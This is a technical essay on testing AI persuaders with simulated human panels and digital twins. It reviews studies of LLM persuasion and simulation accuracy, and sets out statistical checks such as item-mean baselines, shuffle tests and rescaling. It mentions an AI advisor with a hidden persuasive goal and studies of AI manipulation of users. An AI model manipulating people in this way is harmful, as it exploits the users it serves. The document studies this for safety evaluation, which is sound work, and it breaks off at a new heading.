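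This result is not yet a good basis for a benchmark. The experiment measured whether people trusted wrong answers less than correct ones, and a well-educated person may do that simply because they know the answer. Knowledge clearly mattered, since trust in wrong answers was about one point lower on easy questions than on hard ones. But knowing the answer to a biology exam question may not help someone when a chatbot urges them to invest in a fund.

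The number of ratings also makes the study seem larger than it is. It has about 8,200 ratings (205 people with 40 questions each), and the comparisons between groups of users treat each rating as independent. But 40 ratings from one 25-year-old are evidence about only one young person. If the sample were split into two equal age groups, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations of the individual gaps, and smaller differences could easily be noise.

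Age may also be a proxy for how participants were recruited. If the university recruits were mostly students, the young participants also differed from the Mechanical Turk workers in other ways, such as how much experience they had with online studies. The experiments by Jones and colleagues can't separate the effects of age and recruitment, because the first three used only undergraduates, with an average age of about 21 and a standard deviation of about two years.

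### Questionnaires that measure persuadability

Psychologists have tried to measure persuadability directly with the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale (StP-II), on which people rate how much they agree with statements about themselves. The version used in the first three advisor experiments had 30 statements, three for each of ten traits. Some concern self-control or a taste for risk, such as willingness to bet a day's income on a horse race. Others concern conformity, such as buying brands that other people approve of.

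When Jones and colleagues pooled the three experiments, the advisor succeeded 3.9 percentage points more often for each standard deviation that a person scored above the average (p = .005). The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7 points. The association was positive and of similar size in each experiment, but only the third, by far the largest, showed a reliable association with persuasion success on its own. We would expect this pattern if the effect were real but small and the first two experiments were too small to detect it.

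Even if the estimate is right, the scale is not very good at identifying susceptible people. If scores are roughly normally distributed and the relationship is linear, the top tenth of scorers average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and an advisor would persuade them about 7 percentage points more often than the average person. By comparison, learning that an advisor had been wrong four times lowered its success rate by 46 percentage points in the third experiment.

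One of the ten traits, need for cognition (a disposition to engage in effortful thinking), accounted for most of the association. People who scored higher on it were harder to persuade, again by 3.9 points per standard deviation, so three statements about enjoying hard thinking predicted whether persuasion succeeded about as well as the whole 30-item scale. Their confidence also moved 3.6 points less per standard deviation.

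The researchers tested ten traits, so they needed to correct for false positives. If none of the traits had an effect, ten independent tests would still have about a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result at the 5% level. After correction, need for cognition still predicted changes in confidence (p = .009), but its association with switching narrowly missed significance (p = .054). A positive attitude to advertising and a tendency to act without planning were also associated with more persuasion, but neither association remained significant after correction.

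People who like to think hard would plausibly be better at resisting a fluent model's bad argument about physics, but it is less obvious that this trait would protect them from manipulation through flattery or grief. Participants also completed the questionnaire after the conversations, so embarrassment at being fooled could have changed how they described their own thinking. Researchers who want to use such traits as moderators should measure them before the conversations.

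Participants with higher **self-rated expertise** in physics, logic or probability were more accurate and more confident at the start, but not detectably better at resisting the advisor. In probability, those who claimed more expertise were, if anything, easier to persuade (p = .036). However, only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so this mainly compares beginners with slightly better-informed beginners and is weak evidence about real experts.

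The DeepMind study measured **AI literacy** but doesn't provide a benchmark for testing simulated personas. Akbulut and colleagues gave participants 12 statements about their understanding and use of AI, and a scale of attitudes to AI. Participants in the financial task also answered three questions about interest, inflation and diversification. But the published results compare topics, countries and instructions to the model, not people with high and low scores. The literacy items are also self-ratings, such as whether someone can skilfully use AI at work, so they may turn out to be as uninformative as self-rated expertise. And participants answered them after the experiment, when talking to the model could already have changed their attitude to AI.

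### Country and topic

Country appears to be the best-established moderator. The DeepMind study had participants in the UK (3,590), the US (3,749) and India (2,762). It measured 12 outcomes, covering two kinds of belief change and two kinds of action in each of three domains (public policy, finance and health). All 12 differed between countries. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed in only 5 of 12.

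However, these tests combine people who talked to the AI with the roughly one third who only read information cards, so they compare how often people in each country changed their beliefs or took an action, not how much the AI caused them to. Suppose 30% of Indian participants and 15% of British participants donate money, whether they talked to the AI or read the cards. The test would show a large difference between the countries, even though the AI had no effect in either. Indian participants did make both kinds of commitment more often in the health and policy tasks, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. This could be a difference in susceptibility or in willingness to say yes to a researcher.

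The tasks also differed between the two countries. Indian participants discussed policies such as a reform of farm subsidies, while British participants discussed private school taxes and high-speed rail. The funds and bonus payments differed too. Turning these results into a benchmark would require subtracting the rate among participants who read cards from the rate among those who used AI within each country, then comparing the differences, preferably on the same topic.

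The published counts make that subtraction possible by topic. The table shows how many of the people who initially leaned against the persuader's position ended up favoring it. The model in this comparison had a hidden goal but was not told to use manipulative tactics.

| Domain | Talked to the AI | Read the cards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 62% | 35% | +27 points |
| Public policy | 46% | 31% | +14 points |
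| Health | 41% | 46% | −6 points |

The difference for health was not significant, and the health cards may have been unusually persuasive because they took the form of reviews by other users. But the range is wide, even though the model and the kind of instruction were the same. A person's susceptibility in a political discussion may therefore not predict their susceptibility in one about their savings very well, so a human benchmark from one topic shouldn't be used to approve a simulation of another.

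### Which results can serve as a benchmark

A tester can reasonably demand the following of a simulated panel, using the criteria of sign and size.

| Characteristic | Human evidence | What to require of the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned that the advisor was wrong | Large effect in three experiments, with random assignment | Correct sign and roughly the right size, on similar questions |
| Confidence in the answer | Less switching in four experiments, but no control group | Correct sign for switching only |
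| StP-II and need for cognition | About 4 points per standard deviation in pooled student samples | Correct sign, and no very large gap |
| General trust in AI, age, education | One study of 205 people, with trust ratings as the outcome | Nothing yet |
| Country | Different rates of belief change and action, with AI users and card readers combined | Nothing until someone calculates the AI's effect by country |
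| AI literacy | No comparison of effects in the DeepMind study | Nothing yet |

The test of learned trust is demanding because a simulation has to reproduce two results. Simulated persuadees should become much harder to persuade when they learn that the advisor has been wrong, but not after the same conversations without feedback. They must be as easy to mislead as real students, which could be difficult for a capable model because it can probably answer the physics questions correctly and may identify a bad advisor without being told.

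The personality results are too imprecise to distinguish an effect of 2 points per standard deviation from one of 6, but they can still reveal stereotyping in simulated personas. If describing a persona as one standard deviation more persuadable raises the advisor's success by 20 points on similar questions, the effect is far outside the human confidence interval, and the model is probably exaggerating the described trait.

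The gap in persuasion between age groups or education levels may well be zero, and Coppock's argument makes that a sensible starting assumption for persuasion that relies on information. If a simulation shows old people moving 12 points further than young people, that result is a hypothesis to test on humans. Such a test is feasible. An experiment with 42,000 participants, as many as in the UK study of political conversations, would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as 1.4 points between two equally large age groups, assuming half the participants are in a control group and the standard deviation is 25 points.

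## Checking the average response, and why passing is not enough

Testers usually check a simulation's average effect first, because human experiments measure average effects far more precisely than differences between groups. Simulations are often good at predicting which of several messages will work best on average, but worse at predicting how well a message will work. A simulation can get both right and still be wrong about which people the messages influence.

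### The best case for simulation

In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023), Griffin and colleagues studied the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as more truthful if they have seen it before. Ratings from 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants showed the same pattern. The researchers also simulated an earlier experiment on populist framing of the news, and the simulation reproduced several of the average effects. In the human data, the framing also affected people who felt deprived differently from others, but the simulated data did not show this difference.

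The strongest evidence for simulation comes from a much larger study, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, published in *Nature* in July 2026. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They prompted GPT-4 with each experiment's message and survey question, along with profiles of fictional participants (age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and ideology). They then compared the average simulated answers between conditions, as they would with real participants.

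The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85. Some of the results could have been in GPT-4's training data, but the correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, so memorization is unlikely to explain the accuracy. The *Nature* version also reports high correlations for open-weight models. According to the economist Steve Bickley, combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

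Accuracy was lower on a second set of 15 megastudies (large experiments that compare many interventions at once) with 606 effects, but still comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts. This second set may be closer to what someone testing AI persuaders needs. It is easier to predict that a strong message on one topic will beat a weak message on another than to rank twenty similar attempts to change the same belief.

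GPT-4 also predicted effects that were about twice as large as the real ones. taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, a German newspaper article about the study, points out that human forecasters overestimate effects too. A correlation can't detect this error. If three messages move people by 2, 4 and 6 points, predictions of 4, 8 and 12 points correlate perfectly with the truth, and so do predictions of 12, 14 and 16. This is fine for a tester who only wants to choose the most persuasive message for a human study. But a tester deciding whether a persuader is safe to release needs to know whether it moves people by 2 points or by 12.

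### Accuracy within groups and accuracy about gaps

Bickley reports that GPT-4 performed broadly well across demographic groups in the *Nature* study, with some differences in accuracy that favoured white and Republican samples. But a simulation can predict the effects within each group very well without predicting the gap between groups at all, so this result does not show that GPT-4 can identify which groups are more persuadable.

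The table shows invented effects, in points, of four messages. The simulation predicts the same effect for women and men every time.

| Message | Women | Men | Real gap | Simulated effect, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | +1 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 | −2 | 22 |
| 4 | 15 | 14 | +1 | 30 |

The simulated effects correlate at 0.99 with the real effects among women and 0.98 among men. But the simulation predicts zero for all four gaps between women and men, so it contains no information about them. It scores well within each group because the effects vary much more between messages than between women and men. If Coppock is right that groups respond similarly to the same information, the results of real experiments will often look like this table.

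To test whether a simulation reproduces gaps, a tester has to compare the simulated gaps with the human ones directly. Gaps seem to be harder to simulate than average responses. *The AI interviewer* describes how Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. They recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, which are cases where the size of one effect depends on something else.

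An interaction can involve two experimental conditions and no personal characteristic, so the 47% does not directly estimate how often simulations get gaps in susceptibility right. Some of the original interactions may also have been false positives. Still, a tester shouldn't assume that a simulation that reproduces main effects will reproduce gaps equally well.

### A chatbot that moved mainly the simulated participants

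Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, tested AI persuasion more directly than the *Nature* study, where most of the experiments were not conversations with an AI persuader. In their test, a chatbot tried to persuade American adults to behave in more environmentally friendly ways. They recruited about 1,200 people, built a simulated participant from each person's characteristics, and added invented personas. After exclusions, they analysed 1,129 people, their simulated counterparts and 1,200 invented personas.

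Each participant answered a questionnaire before and after either reading a fixed persuasive text or talking to a chatbot for five rounds. One version of the chatbot asked for personal details and adapted its arguments to them, and the other did not. The table shows the average changes on a 100-point scale, mostly from the version that did not adapt.

| Outcome | Real people | Simulations of those people | Invented personas |
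|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to act sustainably | +0.7 | +10.7 | +18.7 |
| Sustainable consumption | +1.7 | +13.9 | +24.6 |
| Support for climate policy | +1.4 | +5.0 | +10.1 |
| Self-reported behaviour | +0.1 | −20.9 | −16.6 |

The paper's figures for intentions are not entirely consistent. The averages before and after the intervention imply changes of 1.5, 11.6 and 16.9 points instead of 0.7, 10.7 and 18.7, probably because a regression adjusted the later averages. Depending on which set is used, the simulated participants moved roughly 8 to 16 times as far as the people they were based on, and the invented personas roughly 11 to 28 times as far. Either way, using real profiles reduced the exaggeration but didn't come close to removing it.

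The last row of the table covers a question about participants' use of single-use plastic, which Doudkin and colleagues did not expect a short conversation to change. Real people gave almost the same answer twice, while the simulated participants changed their answers by about 20 points. The researchers suggest that this shift reflects social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. This explanation works if a lower score means less plastic, as the description of the question implies, but the paper also describes the lower scores as less environmentally friendly behaviour. Whichever way the scale runs, the conversation could not have changed what participants had done before it. Other testers could include a question about the past as a simple check. If a simulated Ruth reports a lower savings balance for last year after talking to the persuader than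 she did before, her other answers are suspect too.

These numbers are before-and-after changes, not effects, because every group in the study received some persuasion. The comparison between the chatbot and the fixed text is a proper experiment, and it showed almost no difference among real people. Two exceptions had p-values of about .04 and .03, but the study tested so many combinations of outcomes, chatbots and strategies that a few such results would be likely by chance.

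Doudkin and colleagues also used simulation to help choose what the real people saw. They compared a range of persuasion strategies in 15,000 simulated interactions and took the four that seemed most effective into the main study. One strategy asked participants to imagine their future selves. Most of the four made no detectable difference among real people. This doesn't prove that the simulated ranking was wrong, since the rejected strategies might have done no better, but a ranking isn't much use if none of the strategies in it work on real people.

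### Why accurate answers can hide inaccurate effects

Researchers can also check a simulation by comparing its individual answers with real ones. They often do this because they can get the human answers from an ordinary survey instead of running an experiment. The usual score is the average distance between each real answer and the simulated one, but researchers can learn little about effects from it.

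Let $e_i$ be the simulated answer of person $i$ minus the real one. If a tester simulates every participant in an experiment, the error in the estimated average effect is

$$\hat{\tau} - \tau = \bar{e}_{\text{persuaded}} - \bar{e}_{\text{control}}$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the average error in each condition. An error that is the same in both conditions cancels out, however large it is, and an error that differs between conditions does not cancel, however small it is.

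Suppose a persuader raises people's belief by 4 points. One simulation gives answers that are 20 points too high for everyone, whether or not they met the persuader, so it still estimates the effect at exactly 4 points. Another gives answers that are 5 points too high for people who met the persuader and 5 points too low for everyone else, so it estimates the effect at 14 points. The second simulation looks four times as accurate by the usual score, but it would make a weak persuader look dangerous.

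A simulation that ignores the persuader can also predict people's answers well. People's beliefs about climate change or immigration differ by tens of points before anyone tries to influence them, and profiles that include political views explain some of those differences. Leaving out a 4-point persuasion effect adds very little to the total error.

This is how Li and Ji could find that language models were nearly as accurate as regressions at predicting answers in their climate experiment but made about twice the error in the effects. The regressions had an advantage because they were fitted to real answers from the experiment. But chance errors in the human data probably make the models look closer in accuracy to the regressions than they are. If the 59,508 participants were spread evenly over 62 countries and 12 conditions, each country would have about 80 people per condition. With a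 standard deviation of 25 points, even a perfect prediction would miss the measured effect by about 3 points on average. That would account for much of the regressions' error of about 4 points, but only a small part of the models' error of about 9.

Choosing a prompt by the accuracy of its answers can lead to large errors in the effects it predicts. A tester with only survey data would have picked the prompt from Li and Ji that included real answers from similar people, but with that prompt Claude 3 Haiku's error in predicting the effects on tree planting rose from 8 to 44 points on a 100-point scale. Prompting the models to reason from values to behaviour gave the most accurate effects in all three, with an average error of 5.4 to 5.8 points.

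Accurate answers also didn't reveal which populations the models simulated well. Across countries, the correlation between the error in answers and the error in effects was only 0.10. For GPT-4o-mini, the ten countries with the most accurate answers and the ten with the most accurate effects had three countries in common, when random selection would produce between one and two. Li and Ji also found no consistent relationship in two further climate experiments with 20,785 participants. So a panel that answers survey questions like real Chileans might still react to a persuader quite differently from them.

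Without a human experiment for comparison, a tester can at least check whether the simulated effects depend on what the persuader argues. Li and Ji edited three of the climate interventions in three ways: paraphrasing the text, removing its persuasive force, or reversing it. With GPT-4o-mini, reversing a message about the scientific consensus reduced the overestimate of its effect on belief by 4.5 points, as it should in a sensible simulation. For tree planting, the same three edits changed the error by −0.4, +3.5 and −1.3 points, with no clear pattern. A simulated persuadee that over-reacts to trivial arguments would also fail this kind of test. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a simulation can respond in the right direction and still be wrong about the size of the effect.

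### When rescaling works

If a simulation doubles the effect for everyone, dividing its results by two corrects them. Suppose a persuader moves young people by 3 points and old people by 5, and the simulation gives 6 and 10. Halving both numbers gives the right effects and the right gap of 2 points between the groups.

The remedy can fail when the inflation differs between groups. The next table shows two groups of people, equal in size and susceptibility, and two simulations that both double the average effect.

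| | Under 30 | 70 and over | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Simulation D | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Simulation D, halved | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Simulation E | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Simulation E, halved | 2 | 6 | 4 |

A tester who checks only averages can't tell D from E. Halving corrects D completely. Halving E also corrects the average, but it leaves an estimated 4-point gap between two groups that don't differ, and it makes a correct estimate for young people wrong. The tester might then spend the entire safety budget on protecting old people.

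In general, if the simulation multiplies the effect in group $x$ by $k(x)$ and the tester divides everything by one factor $k$, the rescaled gap between groups $a$ and $b$ is

$$\frac{k(a)}{k}\,\tau(a) - \frac{k(b)}{k}\,\tau(b)$$

This equals the real gap if $k(a)$ and $k(b)$ both equal $k$. Otherwise it can create a gap that doesn't exist or hide one that does. If the real effects were 2 points for young people and 6 for old people, a simulation that gave 8 for both would also average 8, and halving its estimates would make the groups look equally susceptible. Errors in opposite directions can cancel across groups, so that the average is right from the start and the tester sees no reason to rescale.

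Estimating even a single inflation factor takes a lot of human data. In an experiment with 1,225 participants and a standard deviation of 25 points, an estimated average effect of 4 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 6.8. If the simulated effect is 8 points, the inflation factor could be anywhere from 1.2 to nearly 7. Several experiments would narrow this range, as long as the inflation is similar in all of them.

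But the amount of inflation varies a lot between studies. Halving the simulated effects would roughly correct the average prediction in the *Nature* study. In the environmental study, it would reduce the simulated participants' change in intentions from 10.7 to about 5.4 points, but real people's intentions changed by less than 2. In the Upworthy experiments that Persson and colleagues simulated, the model's effects were already too small, at 39% of the human ones, so halving them would increase the error.

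The simulation may also add a fixed amount to the real effect instead of multiplying it. Suppose simulated persuadees move about 8 points in any friendly conversation, whatever the persuader says, plus the amount that real people would move. A persuader that moves real people by 8 points then scores 16, and the tester concludes that the simulation doubles effects. If the tester then halves the simulated score of a persuader that has no effect on people, the result is 4 instead of 0, and a harmless system looks moderately persuasive. The right correction was to subtract 8, but the tester can't distinguish the two kinds of error with results from only one persuader. The tester needs human results for at least two persuaders of clearly different strength and, to correct a gap between groups, needs those results for each group separately.

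## Checking whether a persona predicts the individual

Rescaling can correct the average for a whole panel or a group, but it can't fix a simulation that gives one person's answers to another. With a digital twin, a tester can check for this by asking the real person the same questions. Twins contain some information about the individual, but the usual accuracy scores greatly overstate how much.

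### The 85% result

The best-known evidence for twins comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer asked 1,052 American adults about their lives and their views on society, for about two hours each. The researchers put each person's whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. They compared the twins' answers with the people's on 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour.

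The twins chose the same answer as the person 68.85% of the time. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the headline result that the twins matched people 85% as well as people matched themselves.

A predictor that uses no information about anybody also scores well, so the 85% doesn't mean that the twins captured 85% of what makes people different. If 80% of people give the same answer to a question, always predicting that answer is right 80% of the time. Park and colleagues report how well this strategy works in a 2026 revision of the study, which uses the newer model Claude Opus 5.5. The last column of the table scores each method on a scale where 0% is the accuracy of always predicting the most common answer and 100% is how consistently people repeat their own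 answers.

| Prediction | Matches the person's answer | Relative to the person's own consistency | Progress beyond the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic persona | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

So the interviews take the model half the way, and adding the person's other survey answers takes it two thirds of the way. This is the strongest evidence that a rich persona can capture an individual, but it may not extend to questions that have little to do with the interview. The researchers estimate that the interviews directly state the answer to about one question in ten and give a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. In five economic games, which participants played for real money, the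 twins predicted people's choices no better than the average choice did. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth owns shares in it. They collected the data before the company existed but revised the study afterwards.

### Splitting an answer into parts

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) show how to tell whether a simulation's accuracy comes from information about the person or only from information about the question. Among 52 empirical papers in favour of simulated respondents, they found only six that compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions. None of the six, which include the first version of Park and colleagues' study, checked whether the simulation did better than predicting the average human answer to each question for everyone.

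Their method breaks down an answer in three steps. The table shows invented ratings, from 0 to 100, of how much three people agree with three statements. The number in brackets is each rating's difference from the average.

| | Companies can be trusted with personal data | The government should spend more on health care | New technology is exciting | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 20 (−10) | 90 (+30) | 45 (−5) | +5 |
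| Omar | 50 (+20) | 40 (−20) | 50 (0) | 0 |
| Beth | 20 (−10) | 50 (−10) | 55 (+5) | −5 |
| Average | 30 | 60 | 50 | |

The first step is to split each answer into the *item mean*, the average human answer to that question, and the person's *deviation* from it. Ruth's 90 on health care is the item mean of 60 plus a deviation of 30. If a simulation outputs the item mean for everybody, its errors are these deviations. Their average size here is 12 points, so the simulation scores 88 out of 100 on the usual accuracy measure (100 minus the average error). Its predictions for Ruth also correlate at 0.94 with her answers across the three questions, because the statement she agrees with most is also the most popular one.

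Ahn and colleagues test whether a simulation distinguishes between individuals by subtracting the item mean from both the real and the simulated answers, then correlating the resulting deviations. The square of that correlation is the share of the variance in deviations that the simulation explains. A simulation that predicts the item mean for everyone explains none of this variance.

The second step allows for people's inconsistency. Suppose Ruth answers the health care question again a month later and gives 80, while the item mean is still 60, so her deviation has shrunk from 30 to 20. The part of a deviation that recurs when people answer again is *stable signal*, and the rest is *noise*, which no simulation could predict. To separate them, researchers need the same people to answer the same questions twice.

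The third step splits the stable signal into a *person signal* and a *person-by-item signal*. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the deviations in the table are stable. Ruth's ratings are slightly higher than other people's overall, and her average deviation of +5 is her person signal. Subtracting it from her three deviations leaves −15, +25 and −10, which are her person-by-item signal. They reflect her particular distrust of companies and support for health spending. Omar's person signal is zero, so a simulation that captured only people's general tendencies would predict average ratings for him, even though he is 20 points from the average on two of the three statements.

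### How much the simulations recover

Ahn and colleagues applied the method to four public datasets. The first is Twin-2K-500 (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, *Database Report*, 2025), in which about 2,000 Americans answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. The second comes from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a megastudy that compares 1,784 of the same people with digital twins built from their earlier answers, in 19 new studies on subjects from hiring algorithms to the sharing of misinformation. The third, SocSci210, collects 210 social science experiments with more than 400,000 participants. The fourth contains GPT-3's predictions for a political survey, the American National Election Studies (ANES), from the paper in which Argyle and colleagues introduced silicon samples.

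| Dataset | Accuracy of the simulation | Accuracy of the item mean | Variance in deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

Predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than the simulation in all four datasets. Ahn and colleagues call this pattern *item-mean surrogacy*, because the simulation mostly reproduces the average answer to each question. The average has an unfair advantage, since calculating it requires other people's answers to the question, which the models didn't have. A model that comes this close to the average without those answers is useful for estimating averages rather than individual answers. Even the 10.8% for ANES comes mainly from two questions, on party identification and ideology. On patriotism, GPT-3 explained only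 0.05%.

Peng and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion with a different calculation. For each of 164 outcomes, they correlated the twins' answers with the real people's. The average correlation was 0.197. Park and colleagues report much higher correlations for their twins, but Peng and colleagues point out that these were calculated across questions for each person. Item means alone can make such a correlation high, as in Ruth's case (0.94).

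People's inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall. Twin-2K-500 repeated some of its questions after about four weeks, and 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable. The twins explained 5.3%, about 9% of what a perfect simulation could. Most of the stable variance (54.8 of the 61.2 percentage points) is person-by-item signal. The twins recovered about a tenth of that signal, while the same people's earlier answers to the same questions, which were not in the prompts, recovered 58%. The twins recovered about a third of the much smaller person signal.

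The twins also did much better on questions about whether participants themselves supported particular policies. They recovered about a quarter of the person-by-item signal on these ten questions (13.4 of 55.7 points), but less than a hundredth on 29 other questions, most of them from psychology experiments (0.4 of 49.7 points). One likely reason is that the personas included people's party and ideology, which are closely related to support for policies but have very little to do with how someone responds to a psychology experiment. If so, a tester can trust a twin's starting opinion about immigration more than its starting opinion of an investment fund, unless the person's records also cover money.

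Errors about individuals are easy to miss when the totals look good. In the first experiment in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026), GPT-4o-mini received the demographics and party of 1,500 real respondents and predicted whether they approved of President Trump. The overall figure was about four points off, but the model predicted approval for about 20% of the respondents who actually disapproved. If half the sample disapproved, those errors alone would move the total by 10 points, so errors in the other direction must have cancelled much of that shift. The company behind the report, Verasight, sells surveys of real people and benefits if simulations fail. The report's most elaborate simulation can't test individual accuracy because it uses census records with estimated political attitudes instead of people who also answered the questions.

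### Richer personas and fine-tuning

An obvious remedy is to give the model more information about the person. The megastudy tested this by simulating the same people with no persona, with 14 demographic facts, and with a full persona of about 128,000 characters containing their earlier answers. The last column comes from Ahn and colleagues and covers 133 of the outcomes.

| Persona | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Correlation across people | Variance in deviations explained |
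|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 | 0.10% |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 | 2.19% |
| Full | 0.748 | 0.197 | 4.44% |

The full persona is no more accurate than the demographic one, and both are barely more accurate than no persona. Even random answers have an accuracy of 0.629. The other two columns show that the extra detail helps the model tell people apart, though it can barely do so without that detail. In Verasight's second experiment, more information didn't reliably improve even the predicted totals. Adding respondents' voting history and views on tariffs, along with using a newer model, improved the prediction of the midterm vote but worsened the prediction of Trump's approval.

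Other models did no better in the megastudy. With the full persona, GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro explained between 2.19% and 3.44% of the variance in deviations. None of these models is current, but some evidence suggests that newer ones won't solve the problem by themselves. Park and colleagues' interview twins matched 68.85% of people's answers with GPT-4o and 69.4% with the much newer Claude Opus 5.5, although the comparison puts Opus at a slight disadvantage because the researchers removed 27 questions that overlapped with the interview before testing it. The better results in their study probably owe more to how closely the personas relate to the questions than to the model.

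The megastudy personas contain more information than the language models extracted. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients to avoid overfitting, to the same records. It explained 9.0% of the variance in deviations in the megastudy and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language models. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the regression also learned from other participants' answers to the same question. Even so, it explained only a quarter of the 61.2% of variance that is stable in Twin-2K-500, so much of what distinguishes people may be missing from their records.

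Training the model further on human answers (fine-tuning) made the simulated panel look more realistic but made it worse at predicting individuals. In the megastudy, the spread of the simulated answers rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the recovered person-by-item signal fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points of the variance in deviations. In Twin-2K-500, that signal fell from 5.7 to 0.5. A tester who compared only the spread of answers would have picked the model that was worse at predicting individuals.

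In SocSci210, fine-tuning didn't carry over to new studies. One fine-tuned model explained 7.57% of the variance in deviations in its 170 training studies, but only 0.73% in 40 others. GPT-4o-mini, without this fine-tuning, explained 1.77% in the new studies. Park and colleagues got better results when they fine-tuned a model on their own participants' answers and used it to predict answers of the same kind. The model matched the best prompted twins on personality questions. In the economic games, it had a smaller error than any prompted twin, but it did this by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

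### Checks that any tester can run

A tester who has real people's answers can calculate the **item-mean baseline** without running the model again. Ahn and colleagues divide the participants into five groups and predict each person's answer to a question from the average answer of the other four groups, so that nobody's own answer contributes to their prediction. They score these predictions the same way as the simulation's. If the simulation doesn't score higher, its accuracy is no evidence that it predicts individuals. It may still contain some information about individuals, but the tester needs a different check to find it.

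The **shuffle test** checks whether a persona predicts the individual. The tester matches each person's answers with the predictions the model made for somebody else in the same study, then recalculates the variance explained. For example, Ruth's answers might be compared with the predictions for Omar. Each question still has the same set of predictions, with the same average and spread, so any drop in the variance explained must come from separating people from their own personas.

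Ahn and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times with the megastudy. The variance explained fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%, so the twins do contain real information about individuals. Even this small amount can help in planning a human sample, but it is far too little to pick out particular people reliably.

The ordinary shuffle test can't show that a twin is better than a demographic persona, because replacing Ruth's predictions with those for a 25-year-old man removes her demographic information along with everything else. In a stricter version, the tester would swap predictions only between people of similar age and the same sex, party and education. If the score hardly falls, the interviews or survey records add little to the demographics.

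It is also useful to compare the twin's answers with those of the same model without a persona. A twin that agrees more with that model than with its own person is a poor stand-in for the person. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, demographic personas matched the model without a persona 75% of the time and the real person only 61% of the time. Personas built from interviews and survey answers matched the model 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time.

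### From answers to changes of mind

These results concern people's answers, while susceptibility is how much an answer changes. A change is calculated from two answers and includes the noise in both, so it is much harder to predict for an individual than a single answer is.

Suppose answers to a question have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a variance of 625. If 38.8% of that is noise, as in Twin-2K-500, the noise variance is about 242. Subtracting one answer from another doubles it to about 485, provided that the noise in the two answers is independent. Now suppose that a persuader's true effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 5 points, a variance of 25. The largest share of the variance in observed changes that even a perfect simulation could explain is then

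$$\frac{25}{25 + 485} \approx 5\%$$

compared with 61% for a single answer. The noise is probably smaller when the two ratings are ten minutes apart instead of four weeks, since people remember what they said. But if it were half as large, the ceiling would still be only about 9%. A weak correlation between simulated and human changes is therefore not enough to reject a simulation. Testers would need to know the ceiling, and it is difficult to measure, because they would have to persuade the same people of the same thing twice, and the first attempt would affect the second.

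We are therefore inferring that twins that predict individual answers badly also predict individual susceptibility badly. This could be wrong, because errors that are the same before and after the pitch cancel out when we measure the change. But a person's reaction to one particular argument seems a lot like person-by-item signal (how a specific person responds to a specific item), which the twins recovered worst. An interview or survey record may contain nothing relevant to that reaction.

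In Park and colleagues' revised study, twins with both interviews and survey answers were the best at matching individual answers, but they overestimated the effects in five experiments by a median factor of 4.9. Demographic personas overestimated them by a factor of 8.2. As in the environmental chatbot study, richer personas reduced the exaggeration but didn't remove it. These are average effects from only five experiments, and they don't show whether the twins of easily persuaded people are also easily persuaded. To test that, researchers would need to apply the top-tenth criterion to a randomised experiment with the real people.

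## Checking differences by age, education and other demographic traits

A tester can check whether simulated demographic groups differ from each other as much as real ones do, although nobody can check whether a persona's answers shift as far as those of the person it simulates.

A simulation can understate or miss a real gap between demographic groups, or it can stereotype the groups by exaggerating a gap or inventing one. The same model can make both errors, so testers can't assume one and correct for it.

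### Both errors in one study

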